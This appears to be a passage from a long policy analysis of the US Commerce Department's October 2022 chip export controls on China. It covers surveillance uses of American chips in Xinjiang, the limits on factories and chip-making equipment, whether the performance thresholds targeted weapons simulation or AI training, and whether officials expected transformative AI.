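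Much of the technology Kang documented was databases, mapping and analysis software, servers and hard drives. Xinjiang's main policing system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, combined records from many sources and flagged people for reasons such as foreign travel. In one week of 2017 it flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the authorities detained most of them. A Chinese company had copied the platform's software from an IBM product. Engineers told the AP that the authorities preferred Chinese hardware but found foreign software irreplaceable.

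A control on fast chips would have made little difference to that system. It did its damage by combining bank, railway and phone records and giving officers lists they were afraid to question. The software was crude, and at one point engineers rushed to fix a bug so that hundreds of people wrongly marked as high-risk could be released. More computing power also does not solve a problem that Human Rights Watch (2022) described eleven days after BIS released the rule. It warned against overstating China's abilities, because the police often struggled to combine data held by different agencies.

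In 2022, Nvidia wrote on its Chinese social media account that two surveillance companies, Watrix and GEOAI, had used its chips to train patrol drones and systems that identify people by their walk, according to the Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation*. Nvidia told the AP that those relationships had ended and that it does not make surveillance systems or work with Chinese police. The AP did not report which chips the companies used, so it's unclear whether the October 2022 rule would have blocked them.

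Xinjiang's government told the AP that it uses surveillance to fight terrorism and crime and does not target any ethnic group. That claim is hard to reconcile with contracts that specify software for detecting Uyghurs.

### The evidence after the rule

In December 2022, two months after the rule, Chengmai County, on the southern island of Hainan, ordered a $6 million surveillance system that specified Hikvision products, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). IPVM, a surveillance research firm, had obtained the 85-page contract. The software sorted people into three categories, "unknown", "non-minority" and "Uyghur", and the county also required a server with at least eight Nvidia T4 chips, The Register reported.

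At least eight Chinese police projects have required Nvidia and Intel chips for detecting Uyghurs, according to IPVM's *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent*. Nvidia's T4, introduced in 2018 for running trained AI systems, is far below the October 2022 limits. American companies had needed a licence to sell to Hikvision since 2019, but Nvidia said it had no control over "downstream sale of its products".

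A more recent contract involves even more ordinary chips. In *Hardwired Repression*, a report for the American non-profit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched about 420,000 projects that authorities in Xinjiang had approved. One was a $113,000 "smart campus" that the Yanqi Vocational Technical School ordered in October 2024. The school belongs to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation under American sanctions. Fifteen Hikvision terminals were to control entry to its buildings and cafeteria. Each could store 50,000 faces, recognise one in under 0.2 seconds and send an alert with a photograph when a student broke curfew.

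The contract called for ten desktop computers with Intel processors and Nvidia GeForce graphics cards, which people normally buy for gaming. Kondi writes that these computers handled the face recognition. Another Nvidia card was for editing video, which is weaker evidence of surveillance. C4ADS (2026) concludes that the controls leave a "critical gap", since none of these chips came near the limits.

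| Case | Date | American chips | Above the October 2022 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urumqi computing centre | 2016–2019 | Intel and Nvidia processors | No |
| Chengmai County | December 2022 | At least eight Nvidia T4s | No |
| Yanqi school | October 2024 | Intel processors, Nvidia gaming cards | No |
| Planned data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai | Plans from 2025 or earlier | About 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s | Yes |

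The last row comes from a Bloomberg review of investment plans, which RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* summarises. It is the only one of the four cases that involves chips BIS had restricted, and the only one without direct evidence of surveillance. These were plans rather than deliveries. China also builds data centres in its western regions because energy is plentiful there, and much of the computing is for customers in the east.

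Vanderbilt University's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) makes the best case that the controls did matter. It describes a system from Geedge, a Chinese seller of internet-monitoring tools, that would predict people's behaviour from their past actions. Such prediction takes enormous computing power, and the report argues that the American controls "began to bite" on this work before Washington relaxed them. This is plausible, because a system that reads and interprets millions of people's messages needs far more computing power than one that matches faces, and may well need data-centre chips to run as well as to train. BIS's case is stronger if it was worried about future surveillance, but its preamble described what China was already doing.

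Kendler's remark about values suggests another defence, that perhaps the United States should refuse to supply tools of repression so that it takes no part in it, even if China can easily get them elsewhere. This is a respectable reason for a control, whether or not the control slows surveillance. But it applies most strongly to the chips that police use. The October 2022 rule added no restriction on the T4s in a server for detecting Uyghurs, although it did stop an H100 from going to a Chinese hospital.

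### The rule without this reason

BIS could have kept all six controls even if it had deleted every reference to human rights. It gave military reasons for the limits on chips, supercomputers, chip-making equipment, chip factories and US persons, and for most of the 28 organisations. Including the six surveillance companies would have been harder to justify, because BIS had originally listed them only over abuses in Xinjiang. Officials would also have lost a ground for refusing licences to police forces and their suppliers, but they would seldom have needed it because applications already faced a presumption of denial.

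A rule based on human rights alone would have been very different. BIS wrote special controls for chips that exporters know are going into a Chinese supercomputer, and for goods going to advanced chip factories, but none for goods going into a surveillance system. Such a control could have covered the T4s in Chengmai whatever their speed. Kondi recommends similar measures, including mandatory checks on where dual-use technology ends up when exporters send it to regions with documented atrocities.

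Human rights played little part when BIS loosened the chip controls in January 2026. Its conditions for selling H200s to China exclude military buyers and uses, but none addresses surveillance separately. American export regulations generally count national police as military users, so a direct sale to them should not meet the conditions. A private company that sells face recognition to the police might qualify as a buyer, unless it is already on the Entity List.

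## Why the rule also covered chip-making

In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the machines, parts and people that make chips, as well as the chips themselves. It justified the chip-making restrictions separately from its concerns about China using fast chips for weapons design, military AI and surveillance. Its starting point was that a ban on buying chips fails if China can make its own. In its press release, BIS said it wanted to restrict China's ability to "both purchase and manufacture" high-end chips with military uses.

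A ban on sales alone might have helped Chinese chip designers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* reports that critics made this point after Nvidia disclosed its August letter. By one estimate, Nvidia accounted for 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, which left Chinese designers too few customers to grow. Without Nvidia, the critics said, its customers would turn to Chinese rivals. CSIS thought the reasoning sound but incomplete, because the rivals would still need a factory to make their chips. The foreign direct product rule kept them from using foreign factories, and the equipment controls would keep Chinese factories from taking over the work.

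In the preamble, BIS argued that the same machines can make chips for hospitals and for weapons, and pointed to military-civil fusion. It did not use the argument about customers and market share. Its own argument is stronger for controlling machines than for controlling chips, because the seller of a computer can ask who will use it, while the seller of a chip-making machine would have to ask who will use every chip the machine produces for years. The factory's managers may not know the answer.

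In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank on 27 October, the head of BIS said that there were "11 or so" newly listed machines and that only American companies made them. Exporters need a licence to send anything under US jurisdiction, even a replacement pump, to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. BIS also restricted parts for Chinese companies that build chip-making machines, to stop them from copying the machines China could no longer buy. It set no size threshold for those parts, so the control also covers companies that build simpler machines.

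### The three factory limits

BIS defined an advanced factory by the chips it makes, with a different measure for each type.

| Chip type | What it does | Factories covered |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Processes data | Non-planar transistors, or a process of 16/14 nanometres or less |
| DRAM | Holds the data a processor is working on, and loses it without power | Half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less |
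| NAND flash | Keeps data without power, as in phones | 128 layers or more |

A transistor is a switch in which an electrode called the gate turns a current on and off. In a planar transistor, the current runs through a flat channel with the gate on top. As engineers shrank these transistors, the gate controlled the current less well, and some leaked through even when the switch was off. To reduce the leakage, they raised the channel into a thin upright fin, with the gate covering three of its sides. This design, the FinFET, is non-planar. Its successor, the gate-all-around transistor, is also non-planar, with a gate that surrounds the channel.

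The nanometre figure for logic chips once described the size of their features, but is now a label for a generation. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Chinese phone chip from a "7-nanometre-class" process and found its gates 57 nanometres apart (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*). A chipmaker could dispute such a label, but whether a transistor has a fin can be checked under a microscope. The text of the rule covers a factory that meets either the nanometre test or the transistor test, although the press release reads as if it had to meet both. Intel made its first FinFETs, or transistors with fins, at 22 nanometres, so a Chinese plant doing the same would fall under the rule but not under the press release's description of it.

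DRAM and NAND memory chips need other measures. DRAM chips contain lines in a regular pattern, and the rule covers those with a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 18 nanometres or less. The measure for NAND is the number of layers of memory cells, which makers stack to store more data in the same area.

BIS explained in general terms that finer processes make chips faster, more efficient and able to store more, but it did not explain why it chose these numbers. The logic limit was close to what China could make and well behind the leading edge, since Intel had begun mass-producing 14-nanometre processors in 2014. CSIS named two Chinese companies already producing chips covered by the limits, the logic chipmaker SMIC and the memory maker YMTC. Ahmad and Wagner's consultancy, SemiAnalysis, had reported in mid-2022 that SMIC was shipping 7-nanometre-class chips, a generation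 or more past the limit.

Estevez told the CNAS audience that the controls would stop China from "advancing to the most advanced levels". CSIS thought the United States was going further and trying to push China below the level it had already reached. The rule's text supports CSIS's view, because it restricts spare parts for existing production lines, which BIS could have exempted if it had wanted only to stop further progress.

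The NAND limit is the hardest of the three to connect with weapons. A laboratory that can't get 128-layer chips can store the same data on more 64-layer ones, using somewhat more space and electricity. Apple had recently been evaluating YMTC as a supplier for iPhones sold in China, which suggests that much of the factory's output was for consumer electronics.

### The gate-all-around example

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used gate-all-around transistors as its one technical example of why advanced chips matter to armed forces. It had described them in an August 2022 rule as the key to the next generation of chips. They carry more current and have less parasitic capacitance, the unwanted storage of charge that slows switching. BIS said they make a chip 50 percent faster than "bulk technologies" do and are "inherently radiation hardened".

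A radiation particle passing through silicon knocks charge loose, which can flip a stored bit. A very thin channel inside a gate collects less of that charge. BIS mentioned defence and communication satellites, which spend years exposed to radiation, and then returned to its argument about simulating weapons.

The engineering is plausible, but BIS set its limit at FinFETs, the generation before gate-all-around, and SMIC was making FinFETs in 2022. Satellites' need for gate-all-around chips is a reason to keep China from the next generation, but not to stop servicing a 14-nanometre line. "Bulk technologies" is also a loose term. If BIS meant planar transistors, FinFETs had already provided some of the 50 percent gain.

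### Americans in Chinese factories

The hardware controls could not cover machines that had no connection to US technology, so BIS relied on its power to restrict Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction. Until October 2022, it had generally used that power only when people knew their work contributed to such weapons. BIS argued that military-civil fusion had made such knowledge rarer.

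BIS solved this with the same kind of notice it had sent to Nvidia, but published it as a regulation addressed to every American. The notice requires a licence for work that "could involve" support for these weapons, whether or not the person doing the work knows of any such support.

An engineer who knows that a factory makes chips beyond the limits needs a licence to ship items to it, arrange a shipment or service items there, even if nobody can tell what the chips are for. An engineer who doesn't know whether the factory makes such chips still needs a licence for a wide class of chip-making equipment. Machines on the new list require a licence whatever the factory makes.

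These jobs matter because, as CSIS points out, factories often depend on the supplier's staff to give advice and fix faults on site. In October 2022 the Netherlands and Japan, which make many of the other important machines, had not yet agreed to restrict their export. By restricting what Americans could do, BIS was able to disrupt some of this on-site support without waiting for either government.

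Estevez conceded that this control had surprised many people. He said he "was not trying to go after the billing clerk", only people who make decisions or work on the production lines. He had no figure for how many had left their jobs. When a reporter asked what the point of the control was, he answered that letting Americans help China make the best chips, or a supercomputer to use against the United States, "just doesn't seem right to us".

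That view is understandable, but the legal case depended instead on weapons of mass destruction. It relied mostly on the word "could", since almost any advanced chip could end up in a computer that models a warhead. By that reasoning, an American who repaired a machine that makes iPhone memory would be supporting a weapons programme.

### Why BIS did not ask for comments first

BIS was already exempt from the usual requirement to give advance notice. It cited urgency only to explain why it did not use the slower procedure for emerging technologies. It wrote of an "urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions" but did not name those actions.

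BIS left the best reason for haste out of the preamble. According to CSIS, China had been expecting tighter controls and was buying far more equipment than its market needed. A machine delivered during a 60-day comment period would go on making chips for years. BIS's timetable fits this explanation, because the limits on machines took effect the day it released the rule, two weeks before the limits on chips.

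When asked why BIS had acted in October instead of waiting for the allies, Estevez said "the timing just worked out, frankly". He said the rule was very complex, and his staff had been working on it for a while and issued it when it was ready. That doesn't sound like a response to sudden danger, although former officials have also mentioned China's missile exercises around Taiwan that August.

### Do weapons need advanced chips?

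The most common objection to the equipment controls is that weapons don't use advanced chips. Engineers choose a missile's electronics years before it enters service, and factories may build the same design for decades. Engineers also prefer parts with a long record of surviving heat and vibration. The rule left Chinese factories free to make these older chips. Estevez defined them as chips at 28 nanometres and above, and gave washing machines and airbags as examples of their uses.

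Sullivan's dishwasher example supports the objection. The National Interest's *Don't Ignore Chinese Legacy Chips as an Economic and Security Threat* reports that Estevez's own superior, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, gave the Senate a source for the example, citing reports from Ukrainians who had found such chips in captured Russian equipment. Older chips are also common in American military systems, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Letting China Dominate Legacy Chip Production Would Be a Catastrophic Mistake* (2023) points out.

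People repeat this evidence more confidently than it warrants. Raimondo was passing on reports about an army short of parts, which may show what a weapon can run on in an emergency rather than what its designers wanted. CSIS writes that examinations of Chinese military equipment have found it extremely reliant on American chips, but does not give the chips' generation. A proper test would count the chips in a sample of Chinese weapons by generation, and neither side offers such a count. Still, it would be surprising if most weapons in service contained chips from a process that SMIC had only recently mastered.

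The two articles also use the point to call for more controls, and they criticize Washington for neglecting older chips. Critics of the rule use the same fact to argue that the controls on advanced chips do little for security.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the chips that matter most are in data centres, not in weapons. A missile built with old chips may have a better shape because its designers simulated it on a new supercomputer. BIS made this argument more clearly a year later in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), where it wrote that AI models trained on advanced chips could "improve the design and use" of advanced weapons. The reply is a good one, but it makes the case for the equipment controls only as strong as the evidence for the earlier claims about simulation and military AI.

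In 2022, officials also cited uses outside data centres. BIS wrote that China was producing advanced chips "for use in weapons systems". Estevez said the rule targeted the chips needed for the best sensors, radar, seekers (which guide a missile to its target) and precision-guided weapons. Those chips go inside weapons, and the objection applies fully to them.

Estevez's claim is more plausible for factories than for finished chips. The factory limits depend on the production process, while the sales limits depend on the chip's speed. A small, efficient processor that lets a drone recognise a vehicle might come from a 7-nanometre line but be far too slow to fall under the sales limits, so most Chinese customers could still import it. Stopping Chinese factories from making such processors while allowing the imports makes sense mainly if Washington wants to be able to cut off the imports later,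 for instance in a war, though BIS didn't say this was its plan.

A researcher from the Carnegie Endowment asked Estevez whether the rule might harm China's economy more than its armed forces, and whether BIS weighed the two. He said it could be a consideration but national security would override it. He also stressed that the rule affected only a small, high-end part of the chip industry.

### What Chinese factories can make in 2026

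The chip-making controls were based on the assumption that the United States could hold Chinese factories back, which it has partly done. SMIC is well past the 14-nanometre limit, but its best chips are expensive to make, and it can't make enough of them.

Chip factories print circuits with light, and for the finest patterns they use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. SMIC has none, so it uses an older kind of ultraviolet machine and builds up each fine pattern in several steps. To make transistor fins, it prints lines 128 nanometres apart and turns each one into four, spaced 32 nanometres apart. Ahmad and Wagner found that SMIC's newest process, N+3, uses this method to pack transistors about as densely as N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7-nanometre process. N+3 remains well short of the 5-nanometre processes at TSMC and Samsung, according to TechInsights'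 *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025).

SMIC got this far with equipment it had bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. So the stockpiling that BIS had reason to fear had largely happened already.

The extra steps add cost and flaws. Huawei's Kirin 9030, the phone chip made on N+3, performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more work on one watt. Flaws matter more for large chips, because one flaw can ruin a whole chip and a larger chip is more likely to have one. If random flaws spoil one in five phone chips, they will spoil about two in three chips that are five times as large. For this reason, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3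 is not a viable process for the big chips that train AI.

China makes AI chips on its 7-nanometre-class lines, but SMIC has too little capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this a more immediate constraint than chip design. Somala and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's total. Each Huawei chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's output would provide about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

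The controls have done less to hold back memory. Ahmad and Wagner found that some of Huawei's phones contained DRAM that the Chinese company CXMT had made on a process finer than the 18-nanometre limit. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, that in September 2026 CXMT announced mass production of its next generation.

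Chinese toolmakers sell a good deal of equipment for etching circuits and depositing thin films, but have struggled with the machines that print the circuits. China has begun producing immersion machines, the most advanced kind before EUV (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). According to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), it makes about five a year, against ASML's 130, and its EUV prototype has produced no chips. In October a Shanghai start-up showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, while commercial machines need hundreds. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the light source three to five years from mass production. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), written the same month, is similarly cautious.

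These difficulties are not all due to BIS. The most important is probably the lack of EUV machines, which the Dutch government had kept ASML from selling to China since 2019.

The military benefit also depends on how much computing the PLA needs. Huawei's newest AI chip has about half the power of an H100, so the company's 2026 output is equivalent to roughly 750,000 H100s. That is far too few for China to match American companies in training AI. But the PLA laboratory that wanted 16 H100s in 2025 could get about the same computing power from 32 of Huawei's chips.

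## What the performance limits caught: weapons simulation or AI training

Weapons designers and AI developers both want fast chips, but they need different kinds of arithmetic. The performance limits that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose in October 2022 are therefore evidence of which users it had in mind. They are probably better evidence than the rule's preamble, because the statute influenced how BIS worded its reasons much more than the limits it chose.

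Weapons simulation and AI training differ in the precision they need, which is the number of binary digits (bits) a computer uses for each number. Physics simulations usually need 64 bits, or about 16 decimal digits, because they repeat their calculations many thousands of times and small rounding errors can build up until the result is useless. Neural networks, the systems behind most modern AI, work with much less precise numbers. In 2022 engineers commonly trained them with 16 bits, about three decimal digits, and often ran the finished systems with 8. Shorter numbers need less circuitry, so a chip can do many more calculations per second with them.

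### The limits on chips

To fall under 3A090, the new classification for advanced computing chips, a chip had to reach both of these limits:

- **Processing:** the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, is 4,800 or more.
- **Communication:** the chip can exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, adding up both directions and all its connections but leaving out its working memory.

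In BIS's two examples, a chip reaches the processing limit if it does 600 trillion 8-bit operations or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Most chips can work at several precisions, and exporters had to use whichever gave the highest score. They could ignore "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a neural network. Nvidia advertises twice the speed for the A100 when it uses sparsity.

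The table applies the processing limit to the A100, using NVIDIA's data sheet (2021). Tensor cores are circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once. This multiplication makes up most of the computation in a neural network and some of it in a simulation.

| Arithmetic | Typical use | Trillion operations per second | Score | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | Running neural networks | 624 | 4,992 | 104% |
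| 16-bit | Training neural networks | 312 | 4,992 | 104% |
| 64-bit, with tensor cores | Some simulations | 19.5 | 1,248 | 26% |
| 64-bit, without tensor cores | Most simulations | 9.7 | 621 | 13% |

The A100 exceeds the processing limit by 4 percent on the arithmetic used for AI, and its link speed is exactly at the communication limit of 600 gigabytes per second. If BIS had counted only 64-bit arithmetic, the A100 would have had to be almost four times as fast to need a licence.

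The formula doesn't single out AI, however. AMD's MI250, a chip designed largely for scientific supercomputers, can do about 90 trillion 64-bit operations per second, according to AMD's specifications. That gives it a score of almost 5,800, so its simulation arithmetic alone would have put it over the limit. But Nvidia dominated the Chinese market for AI chips, and BIS would have had to set a 64-bit limit far lower to restrict the best chip Nvidia had on sale.

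BIS later gave another sign that it wanted to add low-precision arithmetic to its list. Alongside 3A090, it had created a lower tier of entries for less powerful chips and computers. A commenter thought the new computer entry in this tier needed further study alongside an older one. In its October 2023 revision of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that the older entry captured computers with processors of 64 bits or more, while the new one captured lower bit lengths. These lower-tier entries did not restrict ordinary sales to China, so the reply is only indirect evidence about 3A090.

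The limits also kept a good simulation chip from China. Slides from ALCF (2021), a US government supercomputing centre, show the A100 running nine scientific and engineering programs 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as its predecessor, the V100. One was FUN3D, which NASA developed to simulate airflow around aircraft and spacecraft. The A100 would have been useful to a weapons laboratory, even though it fell under the rule because of its performance on the arithmetic used in AI.

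### The August letters

BIS did not explain how it arrived at 4,800 and 600, but its letters of August 2022 suggest that it based them on Nvidia's A100. According to Nvidia's filing about its letter, reproduced in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, the restriction covered the A100, the H100 and any future Nvidia chip that matched or exceeded thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100" in both peak performance and chip-to-chip communication. So BIS was already using a two-part test six weeks before it released the rule. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market* reports that AMD said it could no longer sell the MI250 to China but believed its older MI100 was unaffected.

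The October limits look like the A100's specifications, rounded down. Nvidia's figure of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second became 300 trillion, and the link speed stayed at 600 gigabytes per second. BIS seems to have set the limits just low enough to cover a product that had been on sale for two years, rather than working out how much computing a warhead designer or an AI laboratory needs. The Clinton administration had also based its computer limits on what was on the market, but its aim was to let common machines through, whereas BIS wanted to stop the best ones.

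The government told Nvidia by letter that it was worried about military use, but this is weak evidence for the weapons explanation. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the letter relied on a section of the export regulations that covers only military uses and users in China, Russia and four other countries. BIS therefore had to give a military reason, whatever its officials' main concern was.

### How the A800 escaped

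Nvidia got around the October limits by changing one specification. According to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, the A800 differs from the A100 only in that its link runs at 400 gigabytes per second. The chip's separate connection to the rest of the computer adds 64 gigabytes per second, for a total of 464, well under the limit of 600. The A800 does the same number of operations as the A100 at every precision, so it still scores 4,992 on processing.

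Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that customers could not program it to exceed the limit, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The company would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department. At least two large Chinese server makers were soon offering the chip, one of them in a product it had previously advertised with the A100.

CSIS argued that the White House included the communication limit to target chips designed for the data centres and supercomputers that train and run large AI models. Developers train a large model on many chips at once, and the chips have to keep combining their results, so slow links delay training. Because the controls restricted only chips with fast links, China could still buy powerful chips meant for single machines, such as games consoles.

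That explains why BIS spared games consoles, but it doesn't rule out weapons simulation as a target. A large simulation runs on many chips, each handling one region of the grid and exchanging values with its neighbours after every step. Slow links between chips delay this work too.

A weapons laboratory could buy the A800 and get exactly the same 64-bit arithmetic as in an A100, and a simulation small enough for one chip would lose nothing. The loss was limited for larger jobs, because the fast link connects only the chips inside a server and a separate network connects the servers. Lenovo advertised the A800 as able to "scale up to thousands of GPUs". The chip limits were therefore a very weak barrier to simulation. They were also a weak barrier to AI training, but this was the weakness that BIS complained about. In October 2023 it wrote that certain uncontrolled chips could provide "nearly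 comparable AI model training capability". It then removed the communication limit, so that any chip scoring 4,800 or more fell under the rule however slow its link. BIS said it revised the limits to make sure they covered chips for AI training.

This is the clearest official statement of 3A090's purpose, but it came a year after the original limits. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime, so BIS may have been more focused on AI training in 2023 than in 2022.

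### How many chips make a supercomputer

BIS used a different measure for supercomputers. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can theoretically perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second (100 petaflops), or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a room 65 feet square and 10 feet high. BIS later explained that it meant thousands of processor cores working in parallel in one place, not computers linked over long distances through the internet.

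The number of A100s needed to reach the threshold depends on which of the chip's speeds an exporter uses:

| Threshold | A100 speed used (trillion operations per second) | A100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 petaflops, 64-bit | 19.5, with tensor cores | About 5,130 |
| 100 petaflops, 64-bit | 9.7, without tensor cores | About 10,310 |
| 200 petaflops, 32-bit | 19.5, without tensor cores | About 10,260 |

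Since BIS asked for the maximum theoretical capacity, 5,130 chips is the natural answer. The A100 also has a format called TF32, which stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them using only 19. If BIS counted TF32 as 32-bit arithmetic, fewer than 1,300 chips would be enough, but TF32 probably doesn't qualify as single precision.

AI developers in 2022 mostly used fewer chips than that. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu trained GLM-130B, a large language model, on 768 A100s that summer. Meta trained its OPT-175B model on 992 A100s. A few clusters were much larger, including a 6,080-A100 cluster that Meta announced in January 2022.

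| System | A100s | Maximum 64-bit petaflops | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B training | 768 | 15 | No |
| OPT-175B training | 992 | 19 | No |
| Meta's research cluster, January 2022 | 6,080 | 119 | Yes |

The supercomputer control could therefore reach the largest AI clusters, but it would have missed the one that trained a leading Chinese model. China did not have enough A100s for many clusters above the threshold. Megvii's chief executive estimated that the country had about 40,000 in total, Fortune (2023) reported, which would be enough for fewer than eight such clusters.

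The supercomputer definition fits weapons simulation much better than AI. BIS set no threshold for 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a data centre full of chips that could do only 16-bit arithmetic would not count as a supercomputer, however large it was. An agency trying to define an AI training cluster would be unlikely to leave out the arithmetic that AI developers use most. BIS therefore seems to have used the chip limits to restrict AI and the supercomputer definition to restrict simulation.

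The supercomputer control also made up for some of the weakness of the chip limits. It depends on a system's total capacity, so 5,130 A800s in one room reach the threshold just as 5,130 A100s do. But it applies only if the seller knows where the chips are going. One commenter warned that a Chinese operator could quietly upgrade an ordinary computer past the threshold with parts from several suppliers. BIS replied that it did not expect sellers to get a signed statement from every computer user in China. Instead, it would keep adding supercomputer organisations to the Entity List as it identified them.

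### What the licence estimates show

BIS expected the new controls together to produce 1,700 extra licence applications a year. Of these, 1,600 would concern chips and the computers containing them, and only five would come from the supercomputer control.

The application numbers don't show that BIS cared far more about AI than about supercomputers. A company that wanted to sell A100s for a Chinese supercomputer already needed a licence for the chips, so its application would be among the 1,600. The five are extra applications for items such as slower chips and spare parts that had not needed a licence before. BIS also produced the total because it was legally required to estimate paperwork, and it allowed 29.4 minutes for each application.

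The presumption of denial makes the figures even harder to interpret. Exporters who expect a refusal have little reason to apply, so few applications could mean either that few Chinese customers wanted the chips or that sellers saw no point in applying. Sellers could also switch to products that didn't need a licence. Nvidia told investors that the restrictions had reduced its third-quarter revenue but sales of alternative products in China had largely made up for the loss, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NVDA 3Q23 transcript*.

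One commenter asked that any figures BIS released include applications approved with conditions, returned without a decision or still pending. BIS answered that the law generally requires it to keep such information confidential. Without those figures, outsiders can't check the estimate of 1,600 or tell how many sales the presumption of denial discouraged. At most, the estimate suggests that BIS knew it was interrupting a large commercial trade, not just a few sales to weapons laboratories.

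### How powerful an AI did BIS expect?

The chip limits are good evidence that officials in 2022 were strongly interested in large-scale AI, but they don't show how capable those officials thought AI would become, or when. Officials would have had reason to restrict the A100 whether they expected AI only to sort intercepted messages and improve radar or expected AGI within ten years. The examples of AI work on Nvidia's A100 data sheet were a recommendation system, a language model and speech recognition.

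The performance limits don't measure what an AI system can do or the total computing needed to train one. BIS based them on a chip already on sale, not on a forecast. A fixed limit becomes more restrictive as the best chips improve. That would suit someone who expected AI to grow steadily more important, but Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead in chips also calls for a fixed limit, regardless of AI's importance.

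BIS also left Chinese companies free to rent A100s in data centres abroad, a gap that anyone expecting an extremely powerful Chinese AI system should have wanted to close. When a commenter pointed out that renting could undermine the supercomputer control, BIS answered in 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. The gap is only weak evidence that officials were not expecting a breakthrough soon, because BIS may have doubted that it had the power to stop the renting. In 2009 it had advised companies that renting out computing capacity was not in itself an export.

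## Whether the case rested on expecting transformative AI

The chip limits show that officials cared about large-scale AI in October 2022, but people can care about a technology without expecting it to remake the world. A case for export controls could rest on expecting transformative AI in any of four ways:

1. Officials said in 2022 that transformative AI was coming and gave it as a reason for the controls.
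2. At least one of their arguments fails unless transformative AI is coming.
3. Some feature of the rule makes sense only if its authors expected transformative AI.
4. Officials have since said that they expected it when they made the rule.

Whether an argument fails without transformative AI is a matter of logic and does not depend on what anyone believed in 2022. The other tests concern what officials thought. The best evidence for those dates from before 30 November 2022, because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that day changed how most people in Washington thought about AI.

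### What the documents predicted

Sullivan referred to AI four times in the September 2022 speech, according to the White House text. He named the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, included AI in a list of computing technologies, and mentioned it twice in a sentence about a proposed national computing resource for researchers. He also said that better hardware, algorithms and large datasets were leading to discoveries "in virtually every scientific field". Modern AI depends on all three, so he was probably referring to it there without naming it, but he was describing what it was already doing.

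The speech and BIS's reasons for the rule, as printed in the Federal Register, contain these main claims about the future:

| Claim | Made in | Time frame | What it predicts about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology will define geopolitics | Speech | The 21st century | Nothing specific |
| A few technologies will matter far more than the rest | Speech | "The coming decade" | AI belongs to one of three important families |
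| New military and intelligence capabilities will appear | Speech | None given | Nothing specific |
| China intends to lead the world in AI | Rule | By 2030 | Nothing about what AI will be able to do |
| China intends to at least double its nuclear stockpile and field a nuclear triad | Rule, quoting the intelligence agencies | The next decade | Nothing |
| Gate-all-around transistors are the key to the next generation of chips | Rule | None given | Nothing |

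Neither Sullivan nor the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentioned AGI in these texts or predicted that AI would have a particular capability by a particular date. The BIS press release opens by describing the chips in the present tense, as "used in military applications".

The 2030 date comes closest to a forecast about AI, but it concerns China's ambition to lead the world in AI, which China could achieve even if AI had hardly improved since 2022. The stockpile forecast, which came true early, is the only one with a number, and it isn't about AI. Sullivan applied "coming decade" equally to computing, biotechnology and clean energy, so he can't have meant that AGI made the decade special.

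The government therefore did not state in its written case that it expected transformative AI. Officials revealed a little more when they explained the case in spoken remarks.

### How officials spoke about AI that autumn

In a Brookings interview on 30 September, a week before BIS released the rule, Chris Meserole asked Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council whether the administration wanted more American chip-making to serve the economy or to keep the country at the forefront of AI "for the long haul". Chhabra replied that technological leadership and secure supply chains both mattered, but did not address the point about AI.

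He was more specific when Meserole asked about the August letters to Nvidia. He said they covered only the most advanced AI chips on the market, and that they took account of link speed because it matters when buyers combine many chips. He then described the government's concerns about what some countries might do with such chips, naming modelling, large language models and "obviously, weapons development as well".

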